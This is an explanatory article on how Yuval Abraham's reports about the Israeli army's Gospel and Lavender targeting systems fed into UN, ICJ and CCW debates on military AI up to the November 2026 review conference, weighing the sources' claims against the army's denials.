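# How Yuval Abraham's reports on the Gospel and Lavender entered the international debate on military AI governance

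## What did the two reports say, and how did Israel answer?

Yuval Abraham is an Israeli journalist based in Jerusalem who has investigated how the Israeli army uses artificial intelligence to find bombing targets in Gaza. He writes for +972 Magazine, an independent nonprofit run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and for its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. On 30 November 2023, nearly eight weeks into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October, he published an article that was partly about a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). On 3 April 2024 he published another, in which he revealed a system called Lavender to the public.

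Experts had been warning about AI in war for years. Fortune (2024) observed the day after the second article that much of the coverage of those warnings had focused on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Abraham described AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations, such as what to target, while a person formally decides. Much of the later argument is about whether that person's decision is more than a formality.

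It also depends on three rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires a force to do what is feasible to verify its targets and avoid or reduce civilian harm.

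### The Gospel report

Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including some from military intelligence and the air force, for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, his Gospel report in +972 Magazine. He also used Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and the army's own statements. Most of the article is about bombing policy, and less of it is about AI than its later reputation suggests. It focuses on "power targets", the army's term for high-rises and public buildings. By the army's count, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war. Sources who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

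Abraham's report on the Gospel presents the system as the likely reason the Israeli army had not run out of targets in Gaza. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, more than twice the pace of any of its four previous major operations there. Intelligence sources recalled that in 2014 and 2021, when the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day, it ran out of targets of military value within weeks. On 2 November, the army had announced that it was using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. According to Abraham's sources, the system worked through more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could process and recommended sites to bomb, including the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, even junior ones. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the Israeli news site Ynet earlier in 2023 that the machine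 generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 operation, whereas the army had previously found 50 a year.

The 15,000 figure counts everything the army attacked, and Abraham did not estimate what share came from the Gospel.

A person still looked at each target before an attack, but a former intelligence officer said the check did not need to take long. The title quotes the same officer. Another source, from the army's target-producing division, said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

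The article's most serious claim does not depend on AI. Five sources said that the file on a private home lists how many civilians a strike may kill, so intelligence officers know the number in advance. Commanders then set a limit. One source explained that under a directive of "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. Sources said that in one case the command knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians to reach a single Hamas commander.

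The army replied to +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas uses the population as a human shield. Abraham's intelligence sources agreed that Hamas often deliberately endangers civilians.

The Gospel report is better evidence of how target production worked up to 2021 than of what officers did with AI after 7 October. Its seven sources were anonymous, and several of them drew on earlier operations. The official who said that the army could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank, prefaced this with "to my understanding".

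### The Lavender report

For the second report, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Lavender marks people as targets, unlike the Gospel, which marks buildings.

The officers described a fairly ordinary machine-learning system. The army fed it data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak. According to B., the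 number changed with the threshold, and the system began to include police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. The figure is therefore the length of the list at its longest, not a count of the people the army attacked.

The reported error rate came from a manual check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. The sources said that, because of this result, the army authorised sweeping use of the lists and no longer required officers to look at the raw intelligence behind a name.

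Taken at face value, one error in ten on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. But the sample tested the system at one moment, and a lower threshold would probably let in a larger share of mistakes. The standard for who counted as a militant was also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. The error rate also does not cover the families of people whom the system had marked correctly. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that there was no indication the army had any process for correcting the model while using it.

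The "20 seconds" figure comes from B, who said he spent about that long on each target, dozens of times a day. He checked only whether the person was a man, he said, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. "I had zero added value as a human," he told Abraham. Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of civilian harm, so the figure is one officer's account of one step. Other sources agreed, though, that the army required no other identity check for supposed junior militants. This procedure would not catch the mistake if a marked man had given his phone to a son or brother.

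Where's Daddy? was one of several programs that tracked thousands of listed people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. The sources said the army preferred to strike at home because its surveillance could find people there most easily. This preference explains the deaths of so many relatives better than Lavender's scoring does. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Several times, nobody checked again that the target was home, and the bomb fell when he was not there.

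On the number of civilians whom officers could kill, the sources differed a little:

- For a junior militant, one source put the fixed limit at up to 20 civilians in the first weeks and another at up to 15. B. said that it fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again.
- For a battalion or brigade commander, the army on several occasions authorised more than 100 civilian deaths. One source put the authorised number at about 300 for the strike of 17 October 2023 on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

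The accounts of the timing do not fully agree. The sources dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, yet an officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. In a third account, the tracking list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. People can disagree about dates in a frantic month without having made up the rest, but the disagreement makes it hard to say how many strikes Lavender led to.

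The officers' motives are a partial check on their honesty, because someone who approves of a practice has little reason to invent it. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported from a panel in Perugia that, according to Abraham, some of his military sources feel they took part in crimes, while others see nothing wrong in what they did. Both groups appear in the Lavender report. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer defended accepting the margin of error, arguing that war leaves no time to examine every junior target.

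### What the army denied

The army answered in April 2024 with a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify members of terrorist groups or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. According to the statement, analysts had to examine each target independently, and commanders had to weigh military advantage against civilian harm for each individual strike, not by category. The army defended unguided bombs as standard weaponry and said that most of its munitions were precision-guided. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

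The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) set out its position at greater length on 18 June, in a statement on data technologies last updated on 19 October 2026. The army says that the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects an analyst might look into, while Lavender organises what the army already knows about members of armed groups. By its account, the analyst investigates, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering the law, the necessary precautions and the expected civilian harm. The army also says that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target and that both reduce error.

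The IDF calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously, but Abraham did not claim that they do. His sources said that a person approved every target, though very quickly. Other parts of the IDF's response do contradict the sources. The IDF says it has no program that predicts whether someone is a militant, but the sources described one that scores people by how likely they are to be militants. It also says it assesses every strike individually, which is incompatible with the fixed limits on civilian casualties that the sources described.

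The army and the officers may partly be describing different things when they discuss human review. The army cites what its directives require, while the officers told Abraham what they did under pressure to produce targets. Even when the rules require an independent examination, staff in a hurry may take only a quick look.

In its two statements, the army did not mention Where's Daddy?, say how long an analyst spends on a target, or address the sample that reportedly showed one error in ten. It denied to +972 Magazine that a kill list of 37,000 existed, but did not say how many people the database covers. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published by Opinio Juris, compares the two accounts and notes that the army did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The piece also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who support the army's version.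 They say both tools are used at a very preliminary stage, before legal advisers and senior intelligence officers review the recommendations.

### What later evidence added

The army's own statements confirm that both systems exist and that analysts use them. They are also in some tension with its earlier statements. In December 2023, the army said that AI helped it select many of its targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

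The best evidence against Israel's denial that it used a predictive system is a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit. The colonel described a machine that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, with a threshold that his staff set, and said that the army first used it in May 2021. He also insisted that humans make the final decisions. He does not name Lavender in the passages that +972 Magazine quotes, so it is an inference, though a strong one, that he was describing Lavender.

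Other newsrooms independently confirmed less than the volume of coverage might suggest. The Guardian's April 2024 article drew on accounts that +972 had shared with it, as Fortune noted, so it does not count as separate testimony. The Washington Post did its own reporting later that year. An Israeli intelligence official told the paper that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems, according to the version of the article in the NZ Herald. The army told the Post that, if anything, the tools had reduced civilian harm. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, thought that the army had become willing to accept more civilian casualties and that faster targeting had made the effect worse.

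The army has partly conceded that its rules changed after 7 October. Replying to a New York Times investigation of its conduct in the first weeks of the war, the IDF wrote that the fighting had "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations". But it linked this adjustment to small units in close combat, and did not admit in that reply to permitting 15 or 20 civilian deaths per air strike.

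Abraham himself made the largest addition with *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. It premiered in competition at the Venice film festival in September 2026 and won the special jury prize. Over three years, the directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on rooftops in Tel Aviv, as they explain in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*. The title is the military term for civilian collateral damage. One witness says that 20 "became a benchmark" for acceptable deaths in a strike and that the highest number he can recall being approved was 500, according to The National's *Naza review* (2026).

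This fits the Lavender report closely, and 24 witnesses are harder to dismiss than six. But the same journalist found both groups, his search for the 24 overlapped with his work on the articles, and some of the six may be among the 24. Outsiders cannot check because the filmmakers disguised the witnesses' faces and voices.

The film caused a fierce backlash in Israel. On 1 October the army published a seven-point rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026) reproduced in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The army said that AI had never independently selected targets and that Lavender was a database to assist analysts. It said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in which it expected 500 civilian deaths "or anything close to that number", and that its directives had never automatically authorised putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, whether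 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It added that it examines the aftermath of its strikes and had reviewed hundreds of incidents.

These denials are firmer than those of 2024 because they address specific numbers. But officers could have treated a limit as normal without a directive making it automatic, and denying the figure of 500 does not rule out the approvals for more than 100 civilian deaths that Abraham's sources described in 2024.

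The army's most substantial objection, made to Ben Kimon, was that intelligence staff usually know only the early stages of a process that operational bodies complete, and that the interviewees speculated about the rest. This is a fair objection on proportionality, which commanders are supposed to assess with information that an analyst may never receive. The objection is weaker against A. and B. in the Lavender report, who both served in a target operation room, and it hardly applies to B.'s description of spending 20 seconds on each target.

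## How did UN leaders, human rights bodies and governments react?

### The Secretary-General

On 5 April 2024, two days after the Lavender report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres read reporters a statement marking six months of war, mostly about hostages, hunger and the killing of aid workers. In a short passage on AI, he said he was "deeply troubled by reports" that the Israeli military was using AI to help identify bombing targets, particularly in crowded residential areas, and that many civilians had died as a result. He said no part of a life-and-death decision affecting whole families should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms" (Guterres, 2024, *Secretary-General's press encounter on Gaza*).

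He named neither +972 Magazine nor Lavender, and he referred to "reports" without vouching for them. The timing strongly suggests that he was responding to the Lavender report, and his mention of families fits its account of officers bombing men in their homes. But the Gospel report had also described strikes on homes, so he may have had both in mind.

Guterres reminded the reporters that he had warned for many years about weaponising AI and reducing human agency. He had already called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Lavender report gave him an example for an argument he was already making, though he may have broadened the argument slightly in response. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only recommends targets, but his phrase "no part" seems to include it.

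Guterres called for independent investigations into the military procedures behind the killing of aid workers, not into the AI systems. He then took questions from three reporters, none of whom asked about AI.

### Resolution 55/28

In Geneva on the same day, the 47-member UN Human Rights Council took its first position on the war. Its resolution 55/28, *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024), passed by 28 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions. In paragraph 28, the Council condemned Israel's use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated parts of Gaza, as well as "the use of artificial intelligence to aid military decision-making" that may contribute to international crimes.

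The part of the sentence about AI describes decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Its wording is cautious, since it does not name Israel or any system and covers only uses that may contribute to crimes.

The clause predates the Lavender report, which came out two days before the UN Human Rights Council adopted the resolution. The draft resolution was dated 26 March 2024, eight days before the report, and already contained the clause word for word as paragraph 27. The paragraph number changed because the sponsors later inserted a warning against a large-scale operation in Rafah.

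The sponsors could still have used the Lavender report. They revised the text late on Thursday 4 April and removed several references to genocide, according to *UN rights council demands halt to arms sales to Israel* (2024), a news report on the Justice Info site. Between the draft and the vote they also dropped a condemnation of Israeli actions that "may amount to ethnic cleansing", but they did not change the AI clause.

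That makes the Gospel report, by then almost four months old, the more likely source. This is an inference, because the resolution cites no source for the clause. The drafters could equally have relied on the army's own announcement in November 2023 that it was using the Gospel, or on other newspapers' coverage of it.

Perhaps the Lavender report won the resolution some votes, but the record of the debate gives no sign of it. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2024), 21 delegations speak on the resolution and none mentions AI. A summary can leave out a passing remark, but the argument was clearly about other things:

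- Israel's ambassador, Meirav Eilon Shahar, objected that the Council had still not condemned Hamas. She said that the text denied Israel the right to protect its people, would stop arms sales to Israel but not to Hamas, and put hostages on a par with terrorists. She also called the resolution "a stain" on the Council and the UN.
- The United States said that Israel had not done enough to limit harm to civilians. It voted against the resolution all the same, partly because the text did not specifically condemn the Hamas attacks and partly because it drew conclusions about the conduct of the war "without sufficient evidence".
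- Germany, also voting against, said that the Council should not prejudge investigations into allegations such as the deliberate targeting of civilians.

The American and German complaints about evidence could also apply to the AI clause, but neither government singled it out. Among the supporters, Luxembourg dissociated itself from a paragraph on arms and Finland disputed one on self-defence, but neither questioned the AI clause. So 28 governments voted to condemn some military uses of AI, but it is hard to tell how many of them had considered that clause specifically.

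Human Rights Council resolutions are not legally binding, as UN News explained in *Gaza* (2024), although they carry moral weight and can add to diplomatic pressure. The Council made its most practical request relevant to target-producing software in paragraph 14, which called on states not to export surveillance technology to Israel if they have reasonable grounds to suspect it might be used to violate human rights. According to the officers, Lavender ran on surveillance data. But this request, too, was in the draft of 26 March.

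### South Africa's genocide case

South Africa had cited Abraham by name months earlier. On 29 December 2023, a month after the Gospel report, it took Israel to the International Court of Justice for alleged breaches of the Genocide Convention. Its *Application instituting proceedings and request for the indication of provisional measures* (2023) cites the Gospel report and a Guardian article on the same system in a footnote. The footnote supports a single clause, in a passage about Palestinians killed in their homes, that Israel was "reportedly" using AI to generate up to 100 bombing targets a day.

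South Africa misapplied the figure of 100 targets a day to the war that began in 2023. In the Gospel report, a former chief of staff gave that figure for the 2021 operation. The army's own count for the first 35 days of the war would have been more relevant, though it was not limited to the Gospel's targets.

The mistake does little to weaken South Africa's case, which depends very little on the AI claim. South Africa used the claim to help describe the killing, and told the Court that its application did not depend on a ruling about each incident. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group. To show this intent, South Africa relied on statements by Israeli leaders and on the conduct of the campaign as a whole, including the denial of food, water and medicine.

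The footnote strengthens the case that the Gospel report was a source for the Council's clause. The sponsors of resolution 55/28 recalled the Court's January order in their draft, so they were following a case that had opened with a filing citing Abraham. South Africa was also a Council member and voted for the resolution.

On 16 May 2024, six weeks after the Lavender report, South Africa returned to the International Court of Justice to seek an end to the offensive in Rafah. The Court's *Verbatim Record* (2024) shows that South Africa's agent, Vusimuzi Madonsela, accused Israel of killing civilians and then calling them human shields. He said Israel killed them with 2,000-pound bombs, targeted airstrikes, executions and "its artificial intelligence systems", but he did not name a system or a source in that passage. None of the measures South Africa requested concerned AI. Its written request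 of 10 May asked for withdrawal from Rafah, access for aid workers and investigators, and reports from Israel on its compliance. At the hearing, Adila Hassim, one of South Africa's counsel, also asked the Court to order Israel to cease its military activities throughout Gaza.

Israel answered the next day. Its counsel, Tamar Kaplan Tourgeman, dismissed the accusation that Israel used AI software to decide on targets as based on an unreliable media report, according to Dawn's *Israel claims South Africa wrong about Gaza extermination zones, AI-assisted strikes* (2024), which relayed an Al Jazeera account. Dawn does not identify the media report, but it was probably one of Abraham's. Her answer is a stronger objection to the claim that software "decided" on targets than to anything Abraham wrote, since his sources had said that a person approved each target.

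A court could in principle get better evidence than a magazine article. The judges have ordered Israel to preserve evidence related to the allegations of genocide, and in September Amnesty International (2026) accused Israel of violating that order. If the army kept records of how its officers used Lavender, those records might show how long a typical check took, which no outsider has been able to establish.

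### The UN's human rights experts

The Human Rights Council's special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts who report on a country or a theme. They are not UN staff, and their statements do not commit the UN or its member states.

Ben Saul, the rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, was among the first to respond to the Lavender report. The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* (2024), published on 4 April, includes his comments on the reported decision that officers could kill 15 or 20 Palestinians for every junior Hamas operative. Commanders set this limit, and it would raise the same legal problem if an army adopted it without AI.

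Five other rapporteurs, including Francesca Albanese, who covers the Palestinian territories, and Balakrishnan Rajagopal, who covers housing, issued a joint statement on 15 April. They named the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? and called the revelations about them shocking. They said that, "if proven true", the use of these systems, combined with less human care to avoid civilian casualties, helped to explain how many people had died and how many homes had been destroyed.

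They did not mention Abraham or +972 Magazine in the statement, but they clearly drew on both articles. The statement's references to Where's Daddy? and the bombing of family homes at night with unguided munitions come from the Lavender report, while "power targets" and the reported reason for bombing them come from the Gospel report. Of these early reactions, the statement made the fullest use of Abraham's work.

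As their own evidence of a link between AI and the death toll, the experts said that more than 15,000 people, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", had died in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to have relied heavily on AI to select targets.

This is weak evidence. Israel also bombed very heavily in those weeks and, according to Abraham's sources, loosened its limits on civilian deaths, and either could explain the toll without Lavender. His sources also said that Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war, so the six-week period starts too early. And 15,000 is almost half only when compared with the total of more than 33,000 deaths that the experts give elsewhere in the statement, so they counted everyone killed as a civilian.

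The experts also qualified their comments on the three AI systems with an "if", but called the destruction of housing and services a crime against humanity without qualification. They included acts of genocide among the other crimes it involved. The text of UN News' *News in Brief 15 April 2024* (2024) referred to the "alleged use" of AI, but the headline omitted this caution and described the experts as condemning AI's role in the destruction.

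By mid-2025 Albanese had dropped the condition. Her report to the UN Human Rights Council (2025), on companies that profit from the occupation and the war, also discusses Lavender. In it she wrote that surveillance technologies once used to enforce segregation had become "tools for indiscriminate targeting of the Palestinian population". She argued that Israel's military campaigns had served as a testing ground for products, including "AI-powered targeting tools", which sellers then advertised as "battle-proven". For the advertising claim she cited a LinkedIn post by Israel's defence ministry and a book by the journalist Antony Loewenstein, not Abraham.

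Calling the strikes "indiscriminate" goes further than Abraham's sources did. They described a system that picked out particular men, with too many mistakes and too little checking, and commanders who accepted the deaths of the people around them. That may well be unlawful, but it is different from striking without a specific target.

### Concern, findings and demands

Most of these reactions expressed concern. Guterres and the five experts, in their passage on AI, did so while leaving open whether the reports were true. The Council went further in its clause and condemned, but it did not say that any particular system had contributed to a crime.

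Findings of fact are much scarcer. A finding would require testing what Abraham's sources said against other evidence, such as army records, new witnesses or a study of individual strikes. South Africa made an allegation and attached a press citation. Albanese's 2025 report comes closest in form to a finding, because establishing facts is part of a rapporteur's job, but her line about indiscriminate targeting is an assertion with no footnote of its own. Officials made the claims better known by repeating them but added no evidence. The five experts can't be cited as independent confirmation of the Lavender report, because they relied on the same six officers Abraham did.

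Demands for rules on military AI were even rarer. In that statement, Guterres set out a principle but did not propose how to enforce it. The plainest demand in that first week came from Marc Owen Jones, an academic at Hamad bin Khalifa University quoted by The Business Standard, who wanted people to press for a moratorium on using AI in the war. The officials instead asked for a ceasefire, more aid, an end to arms sales and, in the five experts' case, reparations from Israel and from the countries that had supplied it.

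## Did the reports change the talks on autonomous weapons and military AI?

Governments have worked on rules for AI in weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts to discuss autonomous weapons.

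Abraham's reports had little visible effect on that group, mainly because its subject is autonomous weapons, and Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems.

### Why the working definition leaves Lavender out

The experts negotiated over a draft that their chair kept revising. In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The systems that Abraham's sources described fail most parts of this test:

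- The combination must include a weapon. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel was a weapon or, as far as the sources said, controlled one.
- It must identify and select a target. This is the closest match, since Lavender picked out people and Where's Daddy? signalled when they were home. But an officer still had to approve each target.
- It must engage the target, which none of the three systems did. The definition joins the three tasks with "and", so this alone is enough to exclude them.
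- No operator may intervene in these tasks. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds does intervene, at least formally.

Under the draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a person sets the parameters of its targets. Lavender therefore falls outside the definition because it includes no weapon and an officer approves its targets, not because the army controls its threshold.

The experts reworked the definition at their last session. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the result on 4 September 2026, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. He said that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose for which it was designed. He also said that the definition applies if staff name only a category of target and the system decides which objects in it to attack. It apparently does not apply if staff have "themselves determined" a specific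 group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

The best argument for including Lavender is in Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), which compares the two kinds of system for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They warn that a decision-support system can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. B.'s account in the Lavender report fits that description well, because an officer who checks only that the target is a man has hardly chosen the target himself.

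This argument works better as a criticism of the army than as a reading of the definition. A database does not become a weapon because an officer rushes the check on its output, and by the sources' account people still had to estimate the civilian deaths and carry out the strike. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability makes the argument even harder to sustain, because a nominal check is a matter of how an army uses software, not what the software can do.

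Blanchard and Bruun would question that distinction. They point to the American Patriot missile system, which fires by itself in automatic mode but leaves the decision to an operator in manual mode. In their view, a system's configuration and orders can matter more than its built-in properties. But a Patriot has missiles in both modes. Lavender would come much closer to the definition if an army connected it to a weapon that acted on its output. They note that some experimental programmes already link decision-support software to fire control.

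### Who named the systems in Geneva

Few of the CCW's documents refer to the reports. The clearest references are in two working papers from its annual meeting in November 2024, seven months after the Lavender report. Neither paper names Abraham or +972 Magazine.

The State of Palestine's *Working Paper* (2024) names both the Gospel and Lavender and credits the media, UN experts and NGOs in general. It says that many governments, including some that claim to champion regulation, are comfortable with theory but "reluctant to mention the real-life example" of Gaza. The delegation wanted a binding treaty and, above all, a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people. For the reasons above, such a ban would not have covered Lavender. The delegation's demand for an end to sales of surveillance technology to Israel was more relevant, since Lavender depended on surveillance data.

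The State of Palestine also called the two systems the primary reason for the large number of civilian deaths. Abraham's sources, however, gave at least as much weight to the number of civilians that commanders were willing to kill.

The Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) submitted the other paper on behalf of all its members except Albania. The OIC's *Working Paper* (2024) refers to "some international reports" and calls the Gospel and Lavender "autonomous weapons systems". Those reports probably originate with Abraham, who revealed Lavender. The label is wrong, and the Israeli army could easily and truthfully reply that people approve the targets. Because the OIC used this label, it also did not have to ask for wider talks. The OIC urged the experts to fulfil their existing mandate as early as possible, though that mandate did not cover decision support.

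By 2026 the example had largely dropped out of the working papers. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists five papers for that year's expert sessions, none from the Palestinian delegation or the OIC. One of the five, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), mentions neither decision support nor Gaza. The group PEACEMOMO and a German political foundation did organise a lunchtime side event on military AI "beyond weapons".

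Campaigners had a particular reason to be careful. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) describes how Russia forced the November 2024 meeting into an informal format by objecting to the participation of civil society. When the experts' final session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia accepted the rules of procedure but said it would withdraw its acceptance if non-governmental bodies politicised the work or accused member states, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Israel is a member state, so an NGO that described Lavender in the room could have given Russia a pretext to halt the session. Russia's condition does not explain why governments said so little, but they did much of their bargaining in informal consultations, and some may have raised Gaza there.

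People outside the talks could speak freely. On the first day of the November 2026 review conference, the German site netzpolitik.org published a guest article by Lena Rohrbach, *Maschine am Abzug* ("Machine on the trigger"), that links directly to the Lavender report. Rohrbach (2026) uses the reported 20-second checks to show how time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. However, the article was addressed to German readers, not tabled by a delegation.

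Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, was less specific when the conference ended. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already in use on the battlefield. She did not name a system or war in the remarks quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

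### Should the weapons talks cover decision support?

Blanchard and Bruun, whose work the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded, set out what governments could do about systems like Lavender. They thought the facts could justify any of three approaches and that the choice would depend on what governments were politically willing to do.

Governments could widen the existing talks on autonomous weapons to include decision-support tools. Both raise the question of how much of a decision to use force people may leave to a machine, which diplomats have discussed for a decade. Using the same forum would also save money and time. But armies use decision support for logistics, forecasting and planning as well as targeting, so the experts would have to either focus on the few tools that most resemble weapons or cover everything thinly. The CCW group has also stayed mostly neutral about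 which technology makes a weapon autonomous, so it could miss problems specific to AI and lessons from fields such as health care and law enforcement.

A separate process could deal with those problems, including the surveillance and data collection behind the recommendations. This would suit Lavender better, because much of what the sources described, such as the choice of training data and threshold, happened before anyone chose a bomb. But governments would need time, money and new expertise to agree on what it should cover. They could also end up with two contradictory sets of rules for a system that works as a decision aid in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another.

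Governments could instead give decision support no special treatment and rely on existing law and general principles for military AI. Blanchard and Bruun think this would be flexible but would probably produce high-level language without detailed safeguards. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to an attack on a target that Lavender recommended, but how far an officer may rely on a machine to meet them is unsettled. It is also unclear whether states must review decision-support software for legality before they use it, as they must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

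On balance, the separate process looks like the best fit for the problem that Abraham described. It is also the slowest.

The UN General Assembly had already asked the Secretary-General, in resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024 on AI in the military domain, to collect views with a particular focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. That brought software like Lavender into a UN process, and several replies discussed such software. In April 2025 the researcher Ingvild Bode and colleagues sent a submission specifically on decision-support systems. Peace Movement Aotearoa and the New Zealand branch of Stop Killer Robots sent one on military AI, as did the ICRC. Blanchard and Bruun cite all three on the importance of preserving human agency when armies use AI, including for decision support. Later in 2025, the Secretary-General reported on the views he had received.

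A request for views sets no rules, and in June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun wrote that there was still no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision support. The wider discussion of military AI had begun before Abraham's reports. The United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI on 9 November 2023, three weeks before the Gospel report, and governments had held the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI earlier that year.

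### How the Geneva talks ended in 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the last round, Rohrbach writes, American and Russian delegates challenged wording that had seemed settled for years. To reach consensus, the experts dropped references to ethical standards and human rights, along with a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

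The human check is closer to Abraham's subject than anything else the experts cut. The December draft did not state it in quite those terms. It included provisions for states to ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations involved, particularly for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and to reduce automation bias. But all of these provisions concerned autonomous weapons, so even the stronger wording would not have bound an officer working through Lavender's list. It might have set a precedent, since a government that accepts a human check on a weapon's targets would find it awkward to refuse one for a list of names.

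Support for a treaty had grown in the meantime. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, 66 of them CCW members. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98. This last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because it counts support for a binding instrument, not necessarily for negotiating on that draft. These numbers are not evidence that the reports won anyone over, because the states were backing rules on autonomous weapons, which Abraham had not written about.

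The review conference opened on 16 November with a proposal from the Peruvian chair of the responsible committee to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who covered the talks in the newsletter *Spoiler Alert* and plainly favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline instead. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the usual mark of disputed text. The supporters then made repeated concessions. On the last night a "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday the text still included the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither remained in the text by half past three.

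The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

Russia had argued in September, at a preparatory meeting that the United Nations transcribed, that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also rejects rules that go beyond existing law, according to Rohrbach. Løvold blames both countries for the outcome, though the specific objections he reports from the final night came from Russia.

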